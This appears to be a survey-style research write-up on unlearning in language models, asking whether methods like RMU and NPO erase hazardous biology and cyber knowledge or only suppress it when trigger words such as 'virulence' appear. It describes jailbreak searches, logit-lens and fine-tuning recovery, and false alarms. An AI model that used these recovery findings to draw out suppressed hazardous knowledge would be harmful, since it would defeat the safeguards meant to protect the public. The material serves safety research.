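# Context-triggered suppression in unlearned language models

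## Unlearning, and the difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished language model and leave the rest intact. Privacy law and copyright first motivated it, because a person or publisher may want a company to remove particular texts from a model. Much of the later work is about safety. A model trained on the virology literature can explain parts of it to someone planning an attack. The usual defence is to train the model to refuse, but this often fails against jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a refusal). If the knowledge were removed from the model, a jailbreak could not bring it out.

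The cleanest way to get a model without the unwanted knowledge is to train a new one from scratch on everything except the unwanted texts. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, take this retrained model as the target that unlearning should imitate. Retraining is usually too expensive, so practical methods fine-tune the existing model to approximate the retrained one. But two models can behave alike on a test and still have different knowledge stored in their weights. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ask whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or only makes it harder to reach, much as refusal training does.

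### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and initially represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Zephyr-7B, a small open model that many unlearning studies use, has 32 of them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each part reads the token's running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores give the probabilities for the next token.

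No layer clears the stream, so if an early layer adds something very large, that addition is part of every later layer's input. Each layer also rescales its input to a standard size before processing it, so a huge addition leaves the original content very small.

The rest of this subject depends on distinguishing a model's weights from its activations. The weights are the model's billions of parameters, which are the same for every prompt. Activations are the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer. The knowledge a model keeps between prompts is stored in its weights, while a disruption that happens only on certain prompts appears in its activations.

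An unlearning run needs a forget set, which contains the knowledge to be removed, and a retain set, which contains texts on which the model's behaviour must stay the same. Each set is only a small sample of what it represents. For example, a few thousand virology papers represent "dangerous biology", and some encyclopedia articles represent everything else. A great deal of text is therefore in neither set, and the training objective doesn't directly constrain how the model behaves on it.

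### WMDP and MMLU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced the test that most safety-focused unlearning work still relies on. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Experts wrote them at a total cost of more than $200,000. The questions avoid truly sensitive facts and cover closely related knowledge, such as the techniques a person would need to learn first, so WMDP measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly. To check whether it is a good proxy, Li and colleagues compared it with 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive. Zephyr-7B's scores on the two sets were similar, both before and after unlearning.

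Each question has four options. The tester compares only the model's scores for the letters A, B, C and D and counts the highest as the answer. This produces an answer even when the model would otherwise refuse, so Łucki and colleagues use the same scoring to check whether a model that refuses still has the knowledge.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests the knowledge the model should have kept. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. An unlearning method looks good if it lowers WMDP accuracy towards 25% and leaves MMLU accuracy unchanged. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) proposes a newer method and still reports both benchmarks. It trains on the WMDP texts, with Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

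Researchers read a WMDP score near 25% as forgetting because guessing among four options gets a quarter of the questions right on average. With 1,273 biology questions, guessing would score within about 2.4 points of 25% in 95% of attempts. A score far below that range would be suspicious, since a model must know the right answers to avoid them reliably.

However, a score of 25% is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems. A model would also score 25% if it retained the knowledge but scrambled its own computation before choosing a letter, or if it always picked B and the right answers were spread evenly. The benchmark measures whether knowledge reaches the output in one question format, and no multiple-choice score can distinguish a missing fact from a blocked one.

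### How RMU works

Li and colleagues released a method together with the benchmark: Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It has since become the usual baseline, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still builds on it. Most training methods score a model on its output. RMU scores it on its activations at one fairly early layer, and the recipe is short:

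1. Keep a frozen copy of the original model. Choose a layer, and draw a random vector u of length 1. It stays the same for the whole run.
2. Feed the model a passage from the forget set and read off the activation a of each token at the chosen layer. The forget loss is ||a − c·u||², the squared distance between that activation and the vector u stretched to length c.
3. Feed both models a passage from the retain set. The retain loss is ||a − a_original||², the squared distance between the new model's activation and the frozen copy's.
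4. Average each loss over the tokens, multiply the retain loss by a weight α, and add the two. Adjust the weights to lower the sum, then repeat with fresh passages for a few hundred steps.

In a two-dimensional example with the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, the target c·u is (6, 8). A forget token with activation a = (1, 2) differs from the target by (−5, −6), so its forget loss is 25 + 36 = 61. A second forget token with activation (3, −1) differs by (−3, −9) and has a loss of 90. Training pushes both activations towards (6, 8). If they reach it, the layers above receive the same vector whichever of the two words was in the text.

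If a harmless token has drifted from (2, 1) in the original model to (2.5, 1), its retain loss is only 0.25. With α at 1,200, the value Li and colleagues used for Zephyr-7B, that loss adds 300 to the total, nearly five times the first forget token's 61. Training therefore allows very little drift on harmless text.

For Zephyr-7B, the real settings were layer 7 and c = 6.5. Training changed only the MLP weights in layer 7 and the two layers below it. The biology forget set consisted of the research papers that the question writers had used, and the cybersecurity forget set consisted of passages from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model was not trained on the WMDP questions themselves. Li and colleagues had prepared harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but they found that RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because texts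 too similar to the forget set retaught the model the unwanted material.

The random vector came out of an earlier version of the method, which steered activations in a direction meant to represent a novice. When Li and colleagues analyzed that version, they found that the direction hardly mattered and that the gain came from making the activations longer. Their explanation is that later layers have difficulty processing such long vectors.

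In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) kept c at 6.5 and applied RMU at successively higher layers of Zephyr-7B. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but did little from layer 11 on, where activations on forget texts are already longer than 6.5 and the forget loss never settles. Their fix, Adaptive RMU, sets the target length in proportion to the activation's length in the original model. They also showed that if the steering succeeds, so that every forget token's activation is c·u plus a small error, the next token should hardly depend on the words before it, and the model should produce wrong or nonsensical text with low confidence. The top logits of an RMU model on WMDP questions were indeed lower than the original's. However, the derivation starts from the steered activations, so it does not show what the weights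 still contain.

RMU did well on the benchmarks. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Its score in chemistry, which Li and colleagues had left out of the training, stayed at 45.8%. The biology score is still about five standard errors above the 25% expected by chance. The model may still be using some of its biology knowledge, or some questions may have options that give the answer away.

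The MMLU average also obscures large differences between subjects. The same model's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology and from 65.0% to 45.0% in computer security, but by only about five points in college biology. Li and colleagues describe this as unlearning too much. It could equally be that introductory virology questions contain the same words as the forget set, and that those words alone are enough to disrupt the model.

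### Two other methods: NPO and ELM

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, works on the model's output. The simplest form of unlearning, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards to make each forget text less probable. It has no natural stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that models trained this way ended up producing gibberish on everything. NPO adapts preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse answers, which here are the forget texts. The loss is (2/β)·log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting and r is the probability that the new model gives the text divided by the probability that the original gave it. At the start r is 1, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, the push falls to about 18% of that strength when r reaches 0.1, so training has little further effect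 on texts that the model has already stopped producing. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO doesn't require specifying what the model should write instead. Zhang and colleagues tested it on invented biographies of fictitious authors. Łucki and colleagues adapted it to hazardous knowledge, using questions and answers that GPT-4 had written from the WMDP papers, and added a retain loss. Zephyr-7B then scored 29.5% on WMDP biology, but its MMLU score fell by six points to 52.1%.

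Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), from *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), trains a model to make expert-sounding text on a topic less likely. It runs the original model on a forget text with an "expert in bioweapons" prefix and again with a "novice" prefix. It then multiplies each possible next token's ordinary probability by the ratio of its novice probability to its expert probability, raised to a power η that sets the strength. Suppose, with invented numbers and η = 1, that a technical term has an ordinary probability of 0.6, an expert probability of 0.8 and a novice probability of 0.2, and that a vague word takes up the remainder in each case. The term's weight becomes 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and the vague word's 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. After rescaling, the term has a probability of about 9%. ELM trains the model to match these altered probabilities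 on the forget set and the original ones on the retain set, and for smaller models it adds a loss that keeps the text fluent. The training changes only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to early layers, and leaves the original weights as they were. Zephyr-7B scored 29.7% in biology and 56.6% on MMLU after ELM, close to RMU on both. The gap was wider on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where ELM lowered the biology score to 32.2% and RMU only to 46.2%.

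These objectives differ, but none includes a term that measures whether a fact is still in the weights. RMU rewards activations close to a target, and NPO rewards assigning low probability to certain texts. ELM rewards writing like a novice, which a model can do either because it lacks the knowledge or because it recognises the subject and imitates a novice.

### Two accounts of what the training does

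If unlearning removes knowledge, the weights no longer contain it, so no prompt or internal edit can bring it back without adding new information. The unlearned model would then resemble one retrained without the data, at least in what can be extracted from it.

The rival account is context-triggered suppression, in which the knowledge stays in the weights but the model disrupts its own processing when it detects a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or context. This mechanism can produce a false alarm, when a harmless question containing a trigger sets off suppression, or a miss, when a question about the unlearned material fails to set it off.

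Li and colleagues at first had some reason to think that RMU removed knowledge rather than suppressing it. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from activations, to identify the correct WMDP answers in RMU models. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreak strings on two prompts. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, in fewer than 50 steps, but had not succeeded against the RMU version after 2,500.

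Neither result shows much about whether RMU removed the knowledge or suppressed it. A probe reads activations, and if RMU has replaced the activations on hazardous text with nearly the same large vector every time, the probe can recover little from them, even if the weights still contain the knowledge. According to Huu-Tien and colleagues, the search for jailbreak strings fails for a similar reason. It relies on measuring how the loss changes when a word changes, and that signal is close to zero when the activation hardly changes with the words. Li and colleagues also noted that RMU changed only three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

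The two accounts do come apart on other tests.

| Test | If the knowledge is gone | If a trigger suppresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question that contains a trigger | Correct answer, as before unlearning | Wrong or garbled answer (a false alarm) |
| Hazardous question reworded to avoid the trigger | Score stays near 25% | Score rises (a miss) |
| Internal edit that adds no facts | Score stays near 25% | Score rises towards the original level |

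The first row is limited evidence of suppression, because a high false-alarm rate does not by itself show that knowledge remains. Suppose a model that had never read any virology were put through RMU with virology papers as the forget set. It would learn to send its activations to c·u when the papers' vocabulary appeared, and would then do worse on harmless questions that mention a virus, even though it had no virology knowledge to suppress. A model that had lost its hazardous knowledge could behave the same way. False alarms are therefore good evidence that a trigger exists, but the other two rows are needed to tell whether it suppresses remaining knowledge. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Huu-Tien, Thanh-Tung and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate term, retain-robustness, for how well a model copes with stray forget-set words in harmless questions, and distinguishes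 it from resistance to recovery. The paper nonetheless concludes that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase target knowledge", which false alarms alone cannot establish.

The condition in the last row, that the edit adds no facts, is needed because training a model on virology papers again can raise its WMDP score whether or not the knowledge was there before. Łucki and colleagues sensibly count unlearning as failed if at least one method recovers significant accuracy without changing the weights, or while training only on data with little or no bearing on the target knowledge. RMU fails by this standard, as their own experiments showed. One successful recovery is enough to show that the knowledge was there, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it was gone, because the attempt may simply have been a poor one.

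Unlearning can also remove some knowledge and suppress the rest in the same model. Training might erase some facts and suppress others, or weaken a fact and suppress what is left of it. Suppose a model's score on WMDP biology falls from 64% to 30%, and an internal edit brings it back to 47%, recovering half the loss. Half of the knowledge may be gone, or all of it may still be there and the edit may have undone only half of the suppression. We can't tell which from the score alone.

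## What happens inside an unlearned model when a trigger word appears

If a trigger sets off the suppression, an unlearned model's activations should be close to the original model's until the trigger appears and differ from them afterwards. A researcher can check this without altering either model by running the same text through both and comparing the lengths and cosine similarity of their activation vectors at each layer. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

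### The jump at layer 8

On hazardous prompts, the activations of Zephyr-7B and its RMU version are similar in the early layers but diverge sharply at the start of layer 8, where the RMU model's activations also abruptly increase in norm. This is expected because the input to layer 8 is the output of layer 7, where RMU applies its forget loss. RMU seems to add a large vector to the residual stream at that point, which the later layers then process. The weights of those later layers are unchanged, so they still contain whatever they contributed to answering virology questions, though it may be of little use without what layers 5 to 7 used to supply.

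This comparison covered only a few prompts, and only the last token of each. It shows the layer where the disturbance appears, but not which word triggered it.

Li and colleagues saw a similar jump in Yi-34B, where they applied RMU at layer 15 with a much larger target length, c = 300. After about 200 training steps, activations on the forget texts suddenly grew. Activations on harmless biology and computing texts, which were not in the training data, stayed close to those of the original model. So biology text doesn't always cause the disturbance in Yi-34B, although a figure for a whole set of texts could hide occasional disturbances on harmless ones.

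### The word "virulence"

Łucki and colleagues traced the disturbance through one prompt, a multiple-choice question about the dangers of transferring a virulence factor between microbes. They measured the cosine similarity between every pair of tokens at layer 7 of the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The first 22 tokens are only moderately similar to each other. Token 23 is "vir", the first piece of "virulence", and from there on the similarity between tokens is above 0.8. The original model shows no such change on the same prompt. The word "dangerous" appears earlier in the question but does not trigger the change.

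Łucki and colleagues compare this to a step function, which is zero up to some point and at full strength after it. The only later tokens that differ from the rest are formatting markers at the end of the prompt, which also differ from ordinary words in the original model.

Adding a large shared vector to the activations of unrelated words can make them look alike. Two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (6, 8) to both gives (7, 8) and (6, 9), which have a similarity of 0.99. The difference between the tokens is unchanged, but it is now small compared with what they share. However, similarity would be just as high if the model had overwritten both activations with something close to (6, 8) and lost the difference. Researchers can't tell these two cases apart from similarity alone, which is one reason they went on to delete the shared direction and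 see what came back.

The trace also fades in deeper layers. At layers 20 and 31, similarity between tokens is around 0.3 throughout the prompt, so anyone who looked only at the last few layers could easily miss the step.

### Why one word affects everything after it

The step has a clean left edge because of how attention works. A language model generates text from left to right, so its attention is causal: each token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens, but never on later ones. "Virulence" therefore can't disturb the words before it. It can reach every word after it, in roughly three stages:

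1. In the first layers, attention copies information about "vir" into the vectors of later tokens. This is ordinary processing, and it is how the vector for "transferred" comes to reflect what is being transferred.
2. If a token's vector now contains signs of a hazardous context, the MLPs that RMU changed, in layers 5 to 7, can add the large vector to it, even if the token itself is a harmless word such as "from".
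3. Attention in layers 6 and 7 can also pass on the disturbance itself, from "vir" to the tokens that follow.

How much each route contributes is unknown, because a similarity map shows only the result. Causal attention explains only part of the pattern. It guarantees that "vir" cannot affect the tokens before it, but it does not require the disturbance to last to the end of the prompt, so the persistence is a finding about this model.

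However, this finding comes from one prompt, which isn't enough to tell whether "vir" is a trigger by itself or only after a phrase like "dangerous outcome". Testing this requires swapping words in and out of the prompt.

### An answer that begins well and decays

When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect against bacteria, its answer began with sensible advice to wash hands for at least 20 seconds. The model then misspelled "sanitizer", wrote a grammatical but meaningless sentence about a journey, and ended with a numbered list of fragments. Its answers to questions about viruses and pathogens degraded in the same way.

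They suggest a feedback loop. A model generates one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A mildly hazardous word in the question leads to an answer with more such words, and each one adds to the disturbance until the text becomes incoherent.

This is hard to reconcile with the step function, because if "bacteria" had switched the disturbance fully on, the first sentence should already have been nonsense. Perhaps the disturbance varies in strength, and "bacteria" triggers it more weakly than "virulence" does. Or advice about washing hands may be so predictable that the model can produce it despite a strong disturbance. Łucki and colleagues did not trace the activations during this answer, so their loop remains a hypothesis.

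A more ordinary explanation is that once a model makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of its input, so errors can accumulate without any hazardous words. A further experiment, by Łucki and colleagues, counts somewhat against this. They gave the RMU model a prompt together with the opening of a correct answer, and tried openings of several lengths. The model still continued with nonsense, even though its input contained no earlier mistakes. But a correct answer to a hazardous question is likely to contain triggers of its own, so the experiment doesn't confirm the loop either.

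### Separating hazardous activations from harmless ones

If the RMU model treats hazardous text as a distinct category, its activations on that text should form a separate group. Łucki and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They plotted activations on WMDP questions and on Wikipedia text along the top two directions and found that a straight line would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

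I would expect some separation even without unlearning, because multiple-choice questions about biology differ from encyclopedia articles in both subject and format.

They also dropped the first 40 tokens of each question to make sure the disturbance had already begun. A stronger test would compare hazardous questions with harmless biology questions in the same format, in both the unlearned and original models.

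For an undergraduate thesis, the pseudonymous duahaulaplanh (2026) studied a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, in *Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them*. A probe trained on the RMU model's activations predicted whether the model would output junk, with an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.7. This means a random prompt that led to junk scored higher than a random prompt that led to coherent text more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The result is modest, and a probe that only recognised the subject might have done about as well, because half of the 2,000 prompts were WMDP questions and half were general instructions.

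The thesis used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, to find which features contribute most to the junk direction. In the original model these were generic, with labels such as C++ memory management. In the RMU model they included words related to infectious diseases and terms from medical imaging. One would expect this if RMU had connected the model's existing ability to recognise the subject to the disturbance. It also means at least some of the model's representation of the subject survived, though recognising a text about infectious disease takes much less knowledge than answering a WMDP question.

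The thesis also found that the junk directions for biology and cybersecurity had a similarity above 0.8 at many layers, and took this as a sign of one shared mechanism, but that inference is weak. According to Huu-Tien and colleagues, RMU draws each entry of its random vector uniformly between 0 and 1. Because all the entries are positive, even two vectors drawn independently have a similarity of about 0.75. If the thesis used the same vector for both subjects, the training method itself made the directions similar.

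### Looking for the answer in the middle layers

A model might work out the right answer and lose it before the output. The logit lens checks for this by converting the residual stream at each layer into scores for the vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. In the original Zephyr-7B, Łucki and colleagues could read off correct WMDP answers from layer 19. They then applied the lens to three trained versions of the model and recorded the best layer for each:

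| Training | WMDP biology score at the output | Score at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 48.2% |

After refusal training, the model still computes many of the answers in its intermediate layers, whereas after RMU the lens recovers almost nothing at any layer. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as removing knowledge from the residual stream more effectively, which is accurate if "residual stream" isn't taken to mean "weights". Like the probes that Li and colleagues trained, the lens reads only activations, so it can't be used to determine whether an answer is blocked or lost.

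The same limit applies to the sudden change in activations at the word "virulence". RMU trains the model to produce large, uniform activations on hazardous text, so finding them shows that the training worked but not whether the model still has the hazardous knowledge. Testing for that knowledge requires an intervention such as fine-tuning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* combines measurements of how far activations have shifted with fine-tuning tests of whether the original behaviour returns.

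### Which words in the prompt still matter

The studies so far provide little evidence about methods other than RMU. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested six methods: RMU, gradient ascent and NPO, each with two retain losses, and task vectors, which overtrain a copy of the model on the forget set and subtract the resulting change in weights. They used three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters but looked only at inputs and outputs.

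Zhang, Qian and colleagues deleted one token at a time from the prompt and measured how much the average log probability of the model's answer fell. If the average is −0.5 with the token and −2.0 without it, the token contributes 1.5. The tokens with the largest positive contributions are the key tokens. They then checked whether the key tokens before and after unlearning overlapped enough, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5. For example, if "Harry" and "Potter" were key before and only "Harry" is key afterwards, the similarity is 0.71 and the model counts as having kept its focus on the key tokens.

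One question asked what pay rise NHS staff in Scotland had accepted. The original model answered 6.5%, relying on tokens that included "rise" and "Scotland". The unlearned model answered 7% and no longer relied on them. Across all the questions, models kept their focus less often when they had lost the answer:

| Source of the questions | Kept focus, answer still right (average) | Kept focus, answer now wrong (average) | Still right (RMU) | Now wrong (RMU) |
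|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 69.6% | 35.4% | 66.7% | 56.9% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% | 41.7% | 25.0% |
| WMDP biology | 24.3% | 18.0% | 28.9% | 20.0% |

Zhang, Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on keywords. The difference has the same direction for all six methods on all three sets of questions, which is impressive, but the comparison has a flaw. They measure how much each token contributes to the answer the model gave. When that answer is still right, it is usually the same one the model gave before unlearning, and when it is wrong, it is a different one. A different answer would tend to depend on different words even if unlearning had not changed the model's focus. The WMDP figures are even weaker evidence, because the models had lost focus on the keywords in about three quarters of the questions they still answered correctly.

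The study also doesn't test for a trigger directly. If "virulence" suppresses the right answer, deleting the word should make that answer more likely, so its contribution to the right answer should be negative. Measuring contributions to a wrong answer can't show this. The study does provide evidence that several methods change how the output depends on particular words, but that change could occur with or without a trigger.

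### Changes that don't depend on a trigger

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's outputs and activations even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. The step function is therefore a simplification, because the model already differs from the original before the trigger appears, though the difference may be small.

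NPO can produce a much larger effect of this kind. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined a set of unlearned Llama-3-8B-Instruct models, in which the NPO version wrote incoherent text whatever the input, so no trigger can explain its failure to write. It still scored much lower on WMDP biology (26.8%) than on MMLU (54.6%), so something in the model depends on the subject. Nobody has traced that dependence token by token, as Łucki and colleagues did for RMU in Zephyr-7B.

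## Tests that put trigger words into harmless questions

Unlearning benchmarks usually put questions about the material to be forgotten in one set and questions about everything else in another. A system can do well on both without forgetting anything if it can distinguish the two sets. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Position* using TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They wrote a filter that searches each question and answer for the full name of any author on the forget list and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with a fixed refusal. With the filter, the system withheld at least 99.7% of the answers it was supposed to forget and got every retained question right, even though the underlying model still contained the information about all the authors.

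Harmless questions that mention the forgotten subject don't fit neatly into either set, so researchers use them to measure false alarms.

### Replacing one wrong option

Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one randomly chosen wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in the WMDP biology papers. They left out questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", because the new option might have been a defensible answer to those. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions than on the unaltered ones, presumably because one option had become easy to rule out.

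The RMU version's accuracy fell by 28 points across MMLU and by almost 30 in college biology. (The paper writes these as percentages, but they must be points, because it reports that the MMLU score fell close to chance.) A second version added latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs the activations during training to make the unwanted behaviour harder to bring back. This version scored below chance in every category.

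Scores below chance are odd, because a model with thoroughly scrambled activations should get about a quarter of the questions right. Perhaps the model picks the inserted option more often than it would by chance. A model that picked "SARS-CoV-2" half the time and otherwise guessed among the other three options would score about 17%. The swap may therefore measure a bias toward choosing the trigger word as well as disruption by it, and accuracy alone can't separate the two.

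In their work on random perturbations, Huu-Tien and colleagues repeated the swap on Zephyr-7B with nine methods. Three steer activations: RMU, Adaptive RMU and RSV. RSV adds a random vector to each forget token's original activation. The other six are preference-based and combine NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO) or DPO (direct preference optimisation) with a KL or MSE retain loss. DPO here trains the model to prefer answers like "I don't know". Both retain losses penalise departures from the original model's output probabilities.

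| Method | WMDP | MMLU | MMLU with one option swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| RMU | 28.2% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 28.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| RSV | 28.4% | 56.6% | 48.8% |
| NPO + KL | 27.2% | 55.8% | 29.4% |
| NPO + MSE | 26.2% | 56.2% | 43.2% |
| DPO + KL | 27.1% | 53.7% | 40.8% |
| DPO + MSE | 25.9% | 53.5% | 24.9% |
| SimNPO + KL | 26.8% | 55.9% | 33.3% |
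| SimNPO + MSE | 27.1% | 55.9% | 31.2% |

Huu-Tien and colleagues summarise the damage as an average reduction of 23.3 for the RMU-type methods and 43.3 for the preference-based ones. These are percentages of the original model's 59.8%, so they correspond to falls of about 14 and 26 points. (For the RMU-type methods, the accuracies in the table differ from the ones these rates imply by up to two points.)

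The paper concludes that RMU-type methods are consistently more robust, but the table only partly supports this. NPO with the MSE loss did as well as Adaptive RMU, and 14 points better than NPO with the KL loss. DPO, however, did better with the KL loss than with the MSE loss. The choice of retain loss and its weight seem to matter about as much as the type of method.

### How much the damage varies

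Estimates of how much the swap lowers RMU's score vary widely. On Zephyr-7B, the score fell by 28 points in the first study and about 10 in the second. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, trained ten RMU models, whose scores fell by an average of only 4 points, from 56.5% to 52.6%. The ten altered-MMLU scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the gap between studies. The wording of the prompts might explain a little of it. A sample prompt from Huu-Tien and colleagues contains "SARS-CoV-19", which isn't the name of any virus, though this may be a misprint.

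Other models can lose much more accuracy than Zephyr-7B. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that, after the swap, MMLU accuracy fell from 60.3% to 34.4% for an RMU version of Llama-3-8B and from 58.2% to 27.2% for an RMU version of Mistral-7B. Testing only Zephyr-7B with their settings would have made the problem look moderate.

They also varied c, the length of the vector that RMU trains activations towards. Accuracy on the altered questions tended to fall as c increased. This is good evidence that the false alarms come from the disturbance RMU introduces, since a general loss of ability wouldn't depend on a trigger in the question.

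Huu-Tien and colleagues extracted two-word phrases from the forget documents and used a separate language model to measure how close each phrase was in meaning to its document. The closest phrases lowered accuracy most when inserted as wrong options. So the models seem to respond more to words about the subject of the forget set than to other words in it.

Longer phrases also lowered scores more for most of the methods that were still well above chance. RMU scored 52.7%, 48.3%, 44.6% and 41.8% with phrases of 2, 4, 8 and 16 words. The disturbance may grow with the amount of hazardous text, but the average would also fall if each question either set off the full disturbance or didn't, because a longer phrase is more likely to contain a trigger. The paper gives no scores for the original model on these phrases, so part of the decline may come from clumsier questions.

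Some harmless questions may trigger suppression without an inserted word. In college biology, the RMU version of Llama-3-8B scored 34.7% and that of Mistral-7B scored 25.0%. As with Zephyr-7B's low virology score after RMU, these low scores could come from ordinary vocabulary acting as a trigger or from damaged knowledge. The swap is better evidence because it tests the same model on nearly the same question with and without the trigger.

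### Putting the trigger before the question

When the trigger comes before the question, the model can't pick it as an answer. Ling and colleagues put a complete WMDP example, including its answer, before an MMLU question and scored only the answer to the MMLU question. In one of their prompts, a question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks comes before one about the degree of a field extension in abstract algebra. They adapted this design from SEPS, a mixed-question test by Jeung, Yoon and No (2025).

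These are averages over ten training runs:

| Model | MMLU | One option swapped | WMDP example first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU with LAT | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 72.9% | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 57.3% | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU with LAT | 58.6% | 54.7% | 46.9% |

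Adding the WMDP example lowered the original Zephyr-7B's score by about 2 points and its RMU version's by 27. Attraction to a wrong option can't explain the larger drop, and neither can a general difficulty with long prompts, since the original model had the same prompts. The RMU version could no longer use whatever it had learned about field extensions when text about epidemics came before the question.

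Results for Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, were more mixed. Its RMU version had already lost more than 15 points on ordinary MMLU, so much of the harm didn't depend on a trigger. The WMDP example lowered that version's score by another 13 points but didn't lower the original model's.

The preference-based methods also produced false alarms, though NPO did better than RMU. In separate runs on Zephyr-7B, NPO's accuracy fell from 54.2% on ordinary MMLU to 45.3% when the questions followed a WMDP example, and SimNPO's fell from 52.5% to 33.6%. NPO lost no accuracy when Ling and colleagues swapped an answer option, but Huu-Tien and colleagues' NPO models lost between 13 and 26 points. NPO's false-alarm rate therefore varies between studies, and a comparison between methods may mostly reflect how each team tuned them.

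Models that had barely unlearned showed almost no false alarms. One version of NPO still scored 52.8% on WMDP, and it correctly answered 55.6% of the MMLU questions that followed a WMDP example, about the same as the original model. This suggests that whatever lowers the WMDP score also causes the false alarms. But a model can unlearn more without a matching rise in false alarms. The remedy that Ling and colleagues propose lowers the WMDP score about as far as RMU does and still scores 42.2% on the same MMLU test.

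The damage extends to written answers. On 500 of these prompts, Ling and colleagues scored from 0 to 100 how much of the correct option's text appeared in the model's own answer. The original Zephyr-7B scored 27.9, RMU 18.1 and RMU with LAT 5.5. None of the RMU answers counted as empty, extremely short or highly repetitive, so most were probably wrong in some less obvious way, although this check could miss misspelled or meaningless text.

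### A question about the colour of plants

In one example, Ling and colleagues asked the RMU model which pigment makes plants green, and it correctly answered chlorophyll. They then added a preface that placed the question in a biosecurity risk review discussing pathogens, laboratory safety and policy on toxins, and stated that the prompt requested no operational instructions. The model wrote "This is a saaaa". When they used the same preface and asked which blood cells carry oxygen, it wrote a sentence about people involved in three accidents in 2019.

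These are only two examples, and the paper may have picked striking ones. But the plant question shows suppression, in the sense used here, of knowledge that nobody wanted to remove. The accuracy tables can't show this for any single question. The RMU model gives the answer without the preface, so its weights must contain what it needs to produce it. The preface doesn't change the weights, so it must disrupt the model's processing.

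A shorter trigger had a much weaker effect. Ling and colleagues put either "Context label: general biology" or "Context label: biosecurity risk" before the same harmless question, which could be on a subject as unrelated as accounting. With the biosecurity label, the original Zephyr-7B scored 53.1%, RMU 50.2% and RMU with LAT 42.3%. The scores from single runs are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test had only 64 questions. If so, RMU and the original differ by about two questions, too few to support any conclusion.

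They also compared the logits for the four answer letters. The RMU model's logits differed more from the original model's under the biosecurity label than under the general one. The label seems to affect the model, but usually not enough to change its answer, so a test that measured only accuracy would miss the effect.

### Two questions in one prompt

A prompt can also ask about forgotten and retained material together. Thaker and colleagues paired TOFU questions, asking a model to name one author born in Astana and another born in Accra. Only the Astana author was on the forget list. They could compare the answers with those of a model retrained without the forgotten authors, which named the Accra author correctly but got the Astana author wrong.

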